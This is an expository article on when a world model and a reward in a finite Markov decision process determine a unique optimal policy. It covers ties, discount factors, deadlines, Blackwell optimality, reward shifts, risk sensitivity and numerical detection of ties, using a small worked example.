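# Whether a world model and a fixed reward determine the optimal policy

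## What it means for a model and a reward to determine a policy

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world that responds to its actions. Its two main parts are a world model and a reward. The world model, or dynamics, gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The reward assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in expected total reward. People use MDPs to plan inventories, medical treatments and robot movements, and it is natural to suppose that the world model and the reward together settle how the agent ought to act.

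In a finite MDP that discounts later rewards, the model and reward determine a unique highest expected return from each state, but more than one policy may achieve it. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, remarked that an optimal policy is "not necessarily unique" while the return it yields is, and that all the optimal policies can be worked out from the best returns. In one of Bellman's examples, a machine that may break can dig in either of two gold mines at each stage. The optimal rule is to choose the mine with the higher ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss, and to "choose either" when the ratios are equal.

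### The terms

A finite MDP has finitely many states and actions. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as a patient's health or a vehicle's position, and the agent observes it in full. The *dynamics*, written P(s′ | s, a), give the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. This probability doesn't depend on how the agent reached s. The *reward* r(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking a in s. Some definitions let the reward depend on the next state too, but with fixed dynamics, averaging over next states gives an r(s, a) that leaves the value of every policy unchanged. The *discount factor* γ is here at least 0 and strictly less than 1, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ.

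The meaning of "model" varies in this literature. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use it for the dynamics and the rewards together. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use "world model" for an approximation of the dynamics alone. The narrower sense is more useful here, because "the model and the reward" would otherwise count the reward twice.

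A policy π gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value in a state s is the expected discounted reward of an agent that starts there and follows it:

V^π(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where Rₜ is the reward at step t. The *optimal value* V*(s) is the highest such number that any policy can reach from s. Its companion Q*(s, a) is the highest expected discounted reward for an agent whose first action in s has to be a and which is free to do as well as it can afterwards:

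Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′), summed over next states s′.

When two or more actions in a state share the highest Q*, they are tied.

### The fork

A very small MDP, the fork, shows most of what can happen. The agent starts in s0 and chooses Up, which always leads to s1, or Down, which always leads to s2. Neither action gives any reward. In s1 or s2, the agent chooses a or b and receives that action's reward, and the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9.

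| State | Action | Reward | What follows | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | Up | 0 | s1 | 0.9 |
| s0 | Down | 0 | s2 | 0.9 |
| s1 | a | 1 | end | 1 |
| s1 | b | 1 | end | 1 |
| s2 | a | 1 | end | 1 |
| s2 | b | 0 | end | 0 |

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018) treats an ending as an extra state that leads only to itself and always gives zero reward, so that a framework built for endless sequences can also handle ones that end. The last column can then be filled in by working backwards. The highest return the agent can get is 1 from s1 and also 1 from s2, provided it picks a in s2. Both actions in s0 lead to a state worth 1, one step away, so V*(s0) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

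### Why the value is unique

Working backwards is only possible because the fork has an end. In a world where the agent can come back to the same state, the value of each state depends on the values of others, which may depend on the first one again. The Bellman optimality equation deals with all of them at once:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ], for every state s.

The value of a state equals the reward for the best action there plus the discounted expected value of the next state. With n states, this gives n equations in n unknowns. The maximum over actions makes them nonlinear. A nonlinear system can have no solution or several, but this one always has exactly one because its right-hand side is a *contraction*.

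The right-hand side of the equation turns any guess at the values, one number per state, into a new guess. Suppose two guesses differ by at most 10 in any state. For any given action, the rewards are the same in both calculations and cancel, which leaves 0.9 times the difference between two averages over the same next states. That difference is at most 10, so the results for each action differ by at most 9. Picking the best action under each guess cannot widen the gap, so the new guesses also differ by at most 9, and after another pass by at most 8.1. If the equation had two solutions, the calculation would leave both unchanged, so the gap between them would stay the same. But the calculation shrinks any nonzero gap by at least a tenth, so the gap must be zero and the two solutions must be identical.

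The same shrinkage can also be used to compute the solution. Chen and colleagues show that repeated passes from any starting guess approach the solution, with an error after k passes of at most γᵏ times the original error. In the fork, two passes are enough. Suppose the starting values are 100 for s0, s1 and s2, which is far too high, and 0 for the end. The first pass gives 90, 1 and 1, the second gives 0.9, 1 and 1, and a third changes nothing.

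For the end state, the equation is V = 0 + γV, where γ is the discount factor. The only solution is zero when γ = 0.9, but any number would satisfy the equation if γ were 1, and we would have to set the value to zero ourselves.

The Bellman equation's unique solution gives the highest value any policy can achieve, including policies that remember the whole past. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves this with a short argument. Suppose an agent follows any policy for one step and then receives a bonus equal to the solution's value for the state it has reached. By the Bellman equation, its total cannot exceed the solution's value for the state it started from. The same holds if the bonus comes after any number of steps, and discounting makes the bonus negligible when it comes late enough. The policy's own total reward therefore cannot exceed the solution's value either.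 An agent that takes a maximising action in every state attains this bound.

None of this carries over to the policy. The value is a maximum, and a policy is optimal if it attains that maximum. If two actions are each worth 0.9, the maximum is the single number 0.9, but either action attains it.

### Four readings of "determine"

The question of whether a model and a reward determine the policy could be about the optimal value, the set of optimal policies, the behaviour observed from a given starting state, or a single policy. In a finite discounted MDP, the model and reward always determine the optimal value and the set of optimal policies. Whether they also determine the behaviour or a single policy depends on the case.

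The optimal value function V* determines the set of optimal policies, because a unique V* gives a unique Q* and therefore a unique list of best actions in each state. Grand-Clément proves that a policy that depends only on the current state is optimal in every state exactly when it gives positive probability only to actions on those lists. In the fork, the lists have two entries in s0, two in s1 and one in s2, so 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 of the 8 policies that never randomise are optimal. If policies can randomise, infinitely many are optimal, since any probability of Up in s0 can be combined with any probability of a in s1. In a world where states recur, an agent could also switch between tied actions depending on the time or its history without losing any value.

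Grand-Clément therefore calls it improper, in general, to speak of "the" optimal policy. Many careful authors do so anyway. For example, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) state in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that at least one deterministic optimal policy exists, and call it the optimal policy in the next sentence. This does no harm for their purposes, because any optimal policy will get a good score, but it matters when trying to predict what the agent will do.

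Different policies can produce the same behaviour from a given start, because an agent doesn't act in states it never reaches. Here are the fork's eight deterministic policies, grouped by what they do in s0 and s2. Each row covers two policies, one that picks a in s1 and one that picks b.

| In s0 | In s2 | Policies | Expected reward from s0 | Optimal in every state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | a | 2 | 0.9 | yes |
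| Up | b | 2 | 0.9 | no |
| Down | a | 2 | 0.9 | yes |
| Down | b | 2 | 0 | no |

Six of the eight policies earn the maximum from s0, but only four are optimal in every state. The other two go Up and would mistakenly choose b in s2, but this doesn't reduce their reward from s0 because they never reach s2. An observer who watched episodes from s0 could not tell them from policies without the flaw. The observer would see an agent that earns the maximum take one of three courses: Up then a, Up then b, or Down then a.

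The names for this distinction vary. Grand-Clément calls a policy "optimal" if it does best from the given start and "uniformly optimal" if it does best from every start. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reserve "optimal" for policies that take only optimal actions in all states, and point out that a policy can maximise the return from the start without meeting this condition. It is probably best to use "optimal" for the stricter sense and "optimal from s0" for the looser one. The distinction remains even if every state is reachable, as Skalse and Abate assume. Both s1 and s2 are reachable in the fork, but a policy that always goes Up never reaches s2, so its choice of action there doesn't affect its return from the start.

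A policy can be optimal from the start state without being optimal from every state, even when no actions are tied. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent can go straight to a state that gives a reward of ½ per step forever, or go first to an intermediate state. A good choice there leads to +1 per step with probability ¾ and −1 per step with probability ¼, which also averages ½ but starts a step later. Discounting therefore makes the direct route strictly better. Every policy that takes it is optimal from the start, including one that would make the bad choice at the intermediate state, where its expected reward would be −½ per step.

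Under the looser notion, an average of two policies that are optimal from the start may not itself be optimal from the start. Grand-Clément proves this with a five-state example, and the fork also shows it. Suppose one policy goes Up and chooses b in s2, while another goes Down and chooses a in s2. Each earns 0.9. An agent that tosses a coin between them in every state goes Down half the time and then picks b half the time, so it earns ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.45 = 0.675. If it tossed the coin only once, at the start, and then followed the chosen policy throughout, it would still earn 0.9. Under the stricter notion, an average of optimal policies is always optimal. The two notions coincide when every state has some chance of being the start. If the fork has even a small chance of starting in s2, only four of the six policies remain optimal from the start.

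The fork has no single optimal policy, but an agent's behaviour can be determined even when its policy is not. Suppose that Down gave a reward of 0.1 instead of 0. Down would then be worth 1.0 and Up 0.9, so an agent starting in s0 would have to go Down and choose a to achieve the maximum. Two policies would still be optimal in every state, because the tie in s1 would remain. If every state has only one best action, however, behaviour is determined too, because an agent that achieves the maximum from its start must take that action in every state it reaches.

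### Determined and identifiable

A model and a reward *determine* a policy when they leave only one that is optimal. Richens and colleagues describe three problems that each use two of these objects to find the third. Planning, the problem considered so far, uses a world model and a goal to find a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the goal, or reward, from a policy and a world model. Their own work recovers the world model from a policy and its goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends this result to agents that randomise and to worlds that they see only in part.

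In the backward questions, a reward, model or belief is *identifiable* when no other candidate would have produced the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate call a reward partially identifiable when several rewards fit the same policy. They expect this to be usually the case, since there can be many reasons for doing the same thing.

A model and a reward can determine a policy without the policy determining them, and the reverse is also possible. If the reward is 0.1 for Down and 0 for b in s1, the fork has no ties and exactly one policy is optimal. Doubling all the rewards leaves the same policy as the only optimal one, so the policy is determined under both rewards but doesn't identify which of them the agent has. The policy may not identify the dynamics either. In the original fork, swapping the destinations of Up and Down leaves the same four policies optimal in every state. Richens and colleagues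 can recover a world model from a policy because their agent has to perform well on a large family of goals, whereas the fork has a single reward.

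## What must be fixed besides the dynamics and the reward

The fork had a discount factor of 0.9 and a rule that ranked policies by expected discounted reward. Neither is part of the dynamics or the reward, and changing either can change which policy is optimal.

Delaying a reward makes this easy to check. Suppose choosing a in s2 now gives no reward and leads to an extra state, s3, where the agent receives a reward of 1.2 on the next step before the episode ends. Everything else stays the same. In this delayed fork, Up is worth γ × 1, and Down is worth γ² × 1.2 if the agent picks a in s2.

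### The discount factor

| γ | Up | Down | Best action in s0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.768 | Up |
| 5/6 | 0.833 | 0.833 | either |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.972 | Down |

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls such a change an optimal policy shift. It shows that a deterministic world has no shifts if the reward is 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else. The delayed fork has a shift because it has two rewarded states. In a stochastic world, one rewarded state can be enough. For example, if a short route reaches the goal half the time and a safe route always reaches it but takes one step longer, the short route is better exactly when γ is below ½.

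The discount factor γ can have a very large effect when a reward is many steps away. In an example from *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019), an agent can stay where it is for a tiny reward ε per step, or walk H steps to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Staying is better exactly when ε > γᴴ. If the walk takes 100 steps and γ is 0.9, a reward of 0.00003 per step is enough to make staying better. At γ = 0.99, it would take about 0.37. Denis notes that people usually set γ to around 0.9 without giving a reason.

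### Deadlines

If the agent has to stop after a fixed number of steps, its best action can depend on how many are left. In the delayed fork at γ = 0.9, an agent in s0 with three steps left should go Down. With two left, it would run out of time before collecting the reward of 1.2, so it should go Up. A rule that always picks the same action in s0 can't be right in both cases.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi et al., 2025) defines a policy for a problem with a deadline as a sequence of rules, one for each step. One can instead include the number of remaining steps in the state. An endless discounted problem needs neither, because the agent faces the same decision problem each time it returns to a state.

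### Average reward, bias and Blackwell optimality

Someone with no good reason to pick a particular discount factor could instead rank policies by their *gain*, the average reward per step over an endless run. Rewards collected in a finite time don't affect the gain. The delayed fork ends after two or three steps and gives zero reward forever after, so all eight deterministic policies have a gain of zero and are optimal by this standard, even one that goes Down and then forgoes the prize.

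A policy is *bias optimal* if, among the policies with the highest gain, it collects the most in total above that gain. Up collects 1 and Down collects 1.2, so Down is bias optimal. Bias does not account for delay, so if the slow prize were worth 1, Up and Down would tie even though Up collects its prize sooner.

*Blackwell optimality* is stricter still. It requires a policy to be optimal for every γ above some threshold and below 1. With a slow prize of 1, Up is worth γ and Down γ², so only Up qualifies. With a slow prize of 1.2, Down is better for every γ above 5/6, so only Down is Blackwell optimal.

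These criteria are levels of a single scale, called n-discount optimality. As Denis explains, a policy is n-discount optimal if its lead over any other policy, divided by (1 − γ)ⁿ, does not tend to a negative number as γ approaches 1. Gain optimality is the case n = −1, bias optimality is n = 0, and a Blackwell-optimal policy is n-discount optimal for every n. When both prizes are worth 1, Up leads by γ − γ² = γ(1 − γ). This lead tends to 0, so the policies tie at n = 0, but dividing it by 1 − γ for n = 1 leaves γ, which tends to 1 and breaks the tie in favor of Up.

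Under the finer criteria, an arbitrarily small change in the world can change which policy is optimal. In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman (2025) compare a policy that averages a reward of 2 per step with one that averages 2 + θ but collects less at the start. Only the first is bias optimal if θ is 0, and only the second if θ is positive, however small. Noisy data can never establish that θ is exactly 0, so no experiment can certify the first policy in that case, even though it is the only bias optimal one. For worlds where the agent can get from any state to any other, they prove that certification in finite time is possible exactly when a single policy satisfies the optimality equations for gain and bias together.

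### Why the optimal policy changes only finitely often

Blackwell optimality is useful in a finite MDP because the set of optimal policies stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set out the classical argument. The values of a fixed policy solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients contain γ, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a given state is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero for only finitely many. Because there are finitely many states and deterministic policies, there are only finitely many points where one policy's value can cross another's. The set of optimal policies stays the same between neighbouring crossing points.

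In the delayed fork, Down's discounted return minus Up's is 1.2γ² − γ = γ(1.2γ − 1), which is zero only at γ = 0 and γ = 5/6. Up is best for γ between 0 and 5/6, and Down is best for γ between 5/6 and 1.

Grand-Clément and Petrik construct problems with only two policies in which the optimal one switches any finite number of times, at discount factors chosen in advance. In a simpler example of theirs, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately, while another gives 6 one step later and −8 the step after that. The second is worth 6γ − 8γ², which is more than 1 only when the discount factor γ is between ¼ and ½. A very impatient agent (γ = 0.1) and a very patient one (γ = 0.9) would both take the immediate reward, but an agent with γ = 0.4 would not, so a policy that is optimal at two discount factors may not be optimal between them.

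The same example has a third action, worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ², which equals 1 at γ = ¾ and is lower everywhere else. Taking the immediate 1 is the only Blackwell-optimal choice, and it is optimal for every γ from ½ upwards. But solving the problem at γ = ¾ might give the third action, because the two tie there. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that earlier work often overlooked this possibility. They define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the point above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal, which here is ¾ and not ½. Anyone who knows this number, or an upper bound on it, can find a policy that is both Blackwell optimal and gain optimal by solving one ordinary discounted problem.

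### How close to 1 is close enough

No single discount factor is high enough for every problem. If the slow prize in the delayed fork were 1 + δ, the threshold would be 1/(1 + δ), which approaches 1 as δ shrinks to 0. Bounds on the threshold must therefore depend on how finely the problem's numbers are specified. They usually assume whole-number rewards of size at most W and transition probabilities that are multiples of 1/M.

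Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, state their result in terms of the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which falls to 0 as γ rises to 1. With n states, every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal if ρ is below

1 / (4 W Mⁿ⁻¹ C),

where C is the largest binomial coefficient for n + 1 objects. The delayed fork has five states, counting s3 and the end. Multiplying its rewards by 5 makes them whole numbers, the largest of which is 6, so W = 6, M = 1 and C = 20. The bound on ρ is then 1/480, and any γ above 480/481, or about 0.998, is safe. The true threshold is 5/6, so the bound is cautious but usable. For the same problem, the 2023 formula of Grand-Clément and Petrik asks for a γ within about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵⁰ of 1, which is much closer than ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. Much of the improvement comes from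 comparing each policy only with those that differ from it in one state.

When transitions involve chance, the true threshold can itself be extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues prove this with an example in which an agent can either do nothing or repeatedly accept a reward of −1 for a chance to start along a chain of states. Each link succeeds with probability 1/M, and a failure sends the agent back to the start. The last state gives a reward of 1 per step forever. If M is 10 and there are four links, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and trying is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.9999. Each further link brings the threshold roughly ten times closer to 1.

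Less is known about deterministic worlds, where a wide gap remains between the best upper bound and the hardest known examples. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) gave earlier bounds. The 2026 paper corrects one of them, which relied on a number theory theorem that had been published without a necessary condition. Gain optimality is easier to guarantee in deterministic worlds, where the 1/ρ it requires grows no faster than W times the cube of the number of states.

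In practice, people can search for a suitable γ instead of calculating a bound. Ayoub and colleagues did this when training language models to solve mathematics problems. The model earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and each token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes is a step. With no discounting, a policy's value is simply its probability p of success. With γ slightly below 1 it is approximately

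p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)],

where L is the average length of a successful answer. Accuracy comes first, and brevity breaks ties. If γ is too low, a short answer that is wrong more often can win.

For each model, Ayoub and colleagues chose the γ that gave the shortest answers without lowering accuracy in training. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, answers became 22% shorter for Qwen2.5 7B and 13% shorter for Llama 3 8B, while accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Because they chose γ this way, the results are evidence that a suitable value exists, but not that every value near 1 would work. In a separate test on a smaller model, lowering γ further continued to shorten answers but could reduce accuracy.

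### Which changes to the reward are harmless

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the optimal policies stay the same. Multiplying the fork's rewards by 5 therefore did not change its optimal policies.

Adding the same number to every reward looks just as innocent, but it isn't when the agent can affect how long the episode lasts. Take the delayed fork at γ = 0.8, where Up wins by 0.8 to 0.768, and add 0.1 to the reward for each step:

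- Up is now worth 0.1 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.98.
- Down is now worth 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.64 × 1.3 = 1.012.

Down lasts one step longer, so it collects one more bonus, worth 0.064 after discounting, which is twice Up's earlier lead. Any bonus above 0.05 per step would make the agent go Down.

If the end state instead kept giving a reward of 0.1 forever, every policy's return would rise by 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, and Up would still be better, with a return of 1.3 against 1.268. For endless problems of this kind, Skalse and Abate show that adding a constant is a special case of potential shaping, a family of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the condition for problems that end, which is that any shaping term left over at the end must not depend on the agent's actions. In the delayed fork it does, because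 the agent's choice determines when the episode ends.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for algorithms that learn from demonstrations, includes a pair that isolates the problem. In both tests, an agent can move between two states until time runs out or go to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in the first test and −1 in the second. The rewards differ only by a constant, but the agent should prolong the episode as long as possible in the first test and end it at once in the second.

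Trained agents make the corresponding mistakes. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) studied agents that learn a reward by imitating an expert. When the learned reward was always positive by construction, the agents failed the task in every environment and ran until the time limit. When it was always negative, they did well if finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. If there were other ways, the agents tended to take them and succeeded less often.

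### Attitude to risk

All the criteria so far average reward over chance outcomes. Suppose instead that Up in the fork gives a certain reward of 1, while Down gives 2 or 0 with equal probability, without discounting. The expected total is 1 either way. But if the agent maximises the expected square root of its total reward, Up is worth 1 and Down only ½ × √2, or about 0.71. Up is better under any strictly concave utility, where each extra unit of reward adds less than the one before.

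With a single payment, we can write the utility into the reward by paying √2 instead of 2. With several payments, the utility applies to the total, so the value of the next payment depends on how much the agent already has, and in general the agent has to keep track of its running total.

The usual way to avoid this is to use the entropic criterion, (1/θ) ln E[e^(θS)], where S is the total reward and a negative θ means aversion to risk. Past rewards then don't affect the comparison between actions. With θ = −1, the even chance of 2 is worth about 0.57, and as θ approaches 0, its worth approaches the expected value of 1. However, scaling the reward can now change the optimal policy, because doubling every reward affects the agent's choices the same way as doubling θ.

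Discounting interferes with this criterion too, because it scales rewards. The payoffs of a gamble n steps away are multiplied by γⁿ, so the agent treats the gamble as if its risk parameter were θγⁿ. Suppose that at every step an agent can take a sure 1 or an even chance of 2.2 or nothing, with θ = −1 and γ = 0.9. It should take the sure 1 for the first 18 steps and gamble on every step after that. The best action changes with time even though the state doesn't, so no policy that depends only on the state is optimal.

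Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, find the same pattern in a three-state example, where the agent uses one rule for a number of steps and then switches permanently to another. Blackwell's theorem guarantees a policy that depends only on the state and is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, but such a policy may not exist when the agent is sensitive to risk. A weaker result holds if every action has some chance of leading from any state to any other in one step. The rule that the optimal plan uses at a given step, such as the tenth, then maximises the long-run, risk-sensitive average if the agent follows it forever and γ is close enough to 1.

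The optimal policy can depend on the order in which the two parameters approach their limits. If θ is fixed at −1 and γ approaches 1, the agent in the example above puts off gambling for longer and longer, but if γ is fixed and θ approaches 0, it gambles from the start once θ is close enough. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) shows that when θ is close enough to 0, some policy that depends only on the state is optimal for both the risk-sensitive and the risk-neutral problem. A very slight aversion to risk can therefore break ties, as it does between the sure 1 and the even chance of 2.

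### The checklist

Each row below gives two ways to complete the same specification. Every row except the last uses the delayed fork. The specification must also include the agent's memory if it doesn't observe the full state, and a prior over possible worlds if it doesn't know the dynamics.

| What to specify | Up is optimal with | Down is optimal with |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 |
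| Steps available, at γ = 0.9 | two | three or more |
| Long-run criterion | average reward, tied with Down | bias or Blackwell optimality |
| When a bonus of 0.1 per step stops, at γ = 0.8 | never | when the episode ends |
| Attitude to risk, for a sure 1 (Up) or an even chance of 2 (Down) | aversion | attraction |

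## How to find every optimal policy and test whether there is only one

For a finite discounted MDP with a complete specification, three steps give every policy that is optimal in every state:

1. Solve the Bellman equation for V* and compute Q*(s, a) for every state and action.
2. In each state, list the actions that share the highest Q*.
3. In each state, choose any probabilities over the listed actions that add up to 1.

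The optimal policy is unique if every list has a single entry, and not otherwise.

In the original fork, the last step leaves two numbers free, the probability p of Up in s0 and the probability q of a in s1. The optimal policies form a square with p along one side and q along the other. The four deterministic policies are at the corners, and every other point is a policy that randomises. At p = 0.3, for instance, the return from s0 is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.9, whatever q is.

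### Why the procedure misses nothing

Any policy that only picks listed actions is optimal. *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (Lee, 2026) gives a short proof for deterministic policies, which extends easily to randomised ones. For such a policy, V*(s) in each state equals the reward for the policy's action plus the discounted expected V* of the next state. The policy's own value satisfies the same equation, which has only one solution, so the policy's value is V*.

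Now suppose a policy achieves V* in every state. Its value in s is the average of Q*(s, a) over the actions it might take there, weighted by their probabilities. This average can equal the maximum, V*(s), only if each of those actions has the maximum Q*-value, so the policy never takes an unlisted action.

This second half applies only to policies that are optimal in every state. *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* (2019), which deals with problems that last a fixed number of steps, includes a warning that optimal strategies do not necessarily consist of maximising actions. In the fork, the optimal policies with a non-maximising action are those that go Up but would choose b in s2. Applying the lists only in the states that a policy reaches includes these policies too.

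The first step is unnecessary if one optimal policy is already known. The value of that policy is V*, and one more calculation per action gives Q* and all the ties. The same calculation can check whether a policy is optimal, because if it isn't, some state will have an action with a higher value than the one the policy chooses. This is worth doing with the output of a standard solver, which usually returns a single policy, chosen by an arbitrary rule such as taking the first of the tied actions, without showing whether there are others.

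### Rounding error

A solver can find one optimal policy long before its values are accurate. Let Δ be the smallest action gap in the problem. Lee shows that if every estimate of Q* is off by less than Δ/2, the action with the highest estimate is always optimal. In the fork, only s2 has a suboptimal action, and its gap is 1, so estimates with errors below 0.5 still give an optimal policy. Estimates that are all too high by the same amount do too, because their order is unchanged.

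Finding *all* the optimal policies is harder, because even a tiny error in the computed values can hide a tie. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, while another gives 1 now and 1 on every later step. At γ = 0.9, the second action is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the two are tied. But if a program starts from values of zero and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, its value for the second action after k passes is 10(1 − 0.9ᵏ), which is too low. After 100 passes it is still short by about 0.0003, and a program that stopped there would report the first action as the only optimal choice. If it had started from values that were too high, it would have reported only the second.

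One fix is to keep every action whose estimate is within 2ε of the highest, where ε is the most any estimate can be off. This never loses an optimal action, because the estimates for two tied actions differ by at most 2ε. It may keep some suboptimal actions, but none with a gap of more than 4ε, so the lists are correct once ε is below Δ/4, where Δ is the smallest nonzero gap. But Δ isn't known in advance. More passes will eventually reveal any real gap, but at every stage an exact tie can't be distinguished from a gap that is still too small to detect.

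If the rewards, the probabilities and γ are all fractions, a computer can use exact arithmetic to compare policies without rounding. This works because the values of a fixed policy solve a system of linear equations, so they are fractions too. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic can give the wrong answer even on very small problems. For example, it makes 0.1 + 0.2 slightly larger than 0.3, so it can miss a tie between a single reward of 0.3 and undiscounted rewards of 0.1 and 0.2.

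### How common ties are

Two recent papers seem to contradict each other on whether there is only one optimal policy. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves that almost every environment has exactly one optimal deterministic policy. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) begins by stating that generic MDPs have many.

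Harwood and colleagues fix a reward that depends only on the state and is not the same in every state. They show that, among all possible dynamics, those with more than one optimal deterministic policy have zero volume. If we drew the transition probabilities uniformly at random, the chance of getting more than one such policy would be zero.

For example, suppose action a leads to a prize with probability p, action b leads to the same prize with probability q, and the agent otherwise gets nothing. The possible pairs (p, q) fill a square. The actions tie only on the diagonal where p = q, which has zero area.

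The general proof works the same way. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, and so is the difference between the values of two policies. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. To show that the difference isn't zero everywhere, Harwood and colleagues take a state where the two policies choose different actions and construct a world in which their values differ. In this world, one policy's action leads straight to the state with the highest reward, and all the other actions that either policy takes lead to a state picked at random. The policy with the direct route earns more. Because there are only finitely many pairs of policies, the worlds where at least one pair ties also form a set with no volume. The result also holds for the long-run average reward, and for a fixed number of steps greater than one.

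Random rewards have a similar effect. Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, keep the dynamics fixed and add independent random noise to the reward for each action in each state. If the agent can get from any state to any other, then with probability 1 only one policy satisfies the optimality equation for average reward. The noise needs to differ between actions because two actions with identical consequences in a state tie under every reward that depends only on the state.

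Jhaveri and colleagues' sentence is much more plausible as a remark about the MDPs that people actually write down, which are not random draws. "Generic" can also be a technical term for "all except a negligible set", but in that sense their sentence would be wrong for finite MDPs. For example, an agent might move one square at a time through an empty 5 × 5 grid towards a reward in the top right corner. Going up and going right are equally good in the 16 squares outside the top row and the right-hand column, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 optimal deterministic policies.

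Adding chance to the grid doesn't necessarily make the optimal policy unique. If every move has the same 10% probability of failing and leaving the agent where it was, the value of a square still depends only on its distance from the goal, and all 65,536 policies remain optimal. The ties come from the symmetry and would disappear if each move in each square had its own randomly drawn probability of failing.

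Harwood and colleagues note that the worlds with at least one impossible transition form the boundary of their space, and that this boundary has no volume. Every deterministic world, every board game and every maze with walls lies on it, so their theorem gives no information about any of these. Such a world can still have a single optimal policy, as does the deterministic version of the fork with a reward of 0.1 for Down and 0 for b in s1. But others may have ties, so hand-built problems have to be checked.

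It is also easy to construct ties on purpose. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, gives a recipe that works for any dynamics. Choose any values v(s) you like and set the reward to

r(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Each action's reward then exactly offsets any advantage or disadvantage of where it leads, so every action in every state is optimal. In the fork, setting v to 0.9, 1 and 1 for s0, s1 and s2 gives the original rewards, except that b in s2 earns 1 instead of 0. All eight deterministic policies are then optimal. Batra also shows that any optimal policy becomes the only optimal one if a tiny ε is added to the reward for each action it takes.

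Near-ties may be common even where exact ties have probability zero. If p and q in the prize example are uniform random numbers, they fall within 0.01 of each other about 2% of the time. In a world with 100 independent choices like this, the chance of at least one near-tie is 87%. So even if a theorem shows that the optimal policy is almost always unique, a small error in the reward can still change which policy is optimal.

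### How much error in the reward an optimal policy survives

Suppose the reward in use differs from the intended one by at most η for any state and action. Let D be the largest resulting difference in Q*. For a given action, the immediate rewards differ by at most η. The best values available from the next state differ by at most D, which discounting reduces to γD. So D can't be more than η + γD, which rearranges to

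D ≤ η / (1 − γ).

This is a standard result, and *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves it for continuous states and actions as well. At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the reward changes Q* by at most 0.1.

The gap between two actions depends on both of their values. At worst, the better one falls by D while the other rises by D, so the gap shrinks by 2D, a step that also appears in *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026). An action gap of Δ therefore survives any reward error below

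(1 − γ)Δ / 2.

In the fork with 0.1 for Down and 0 for b in s1, the smallest gap is the 0.1 between Down and Up. At γ = 0.9, the formula guarantees that the optimal policy won't change if the reward is off by less than 0.1 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.005. This bound is quite cautious, since Down actually stays best until the error η reaches about 0.026. Even the most damaging error, which adds η to both rewards along the path through Up and subtracts η from both along the path through Down, changes the gap by only 2 × 1.9η.

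The formula has to cover worlds where errors accumulate forever. If two actions lead to separate endless streams of reward, and the error is −η at every step of the better stream and +η at every step of the other, the gap shrinks by exactly 2η/(1 − γ). For the same gap, the tolerable error in such a world is a tenth as large at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9.

The bound is a guarantee and not a limit, because much larger errors, such as a doubling of every reward, can be harmless too.

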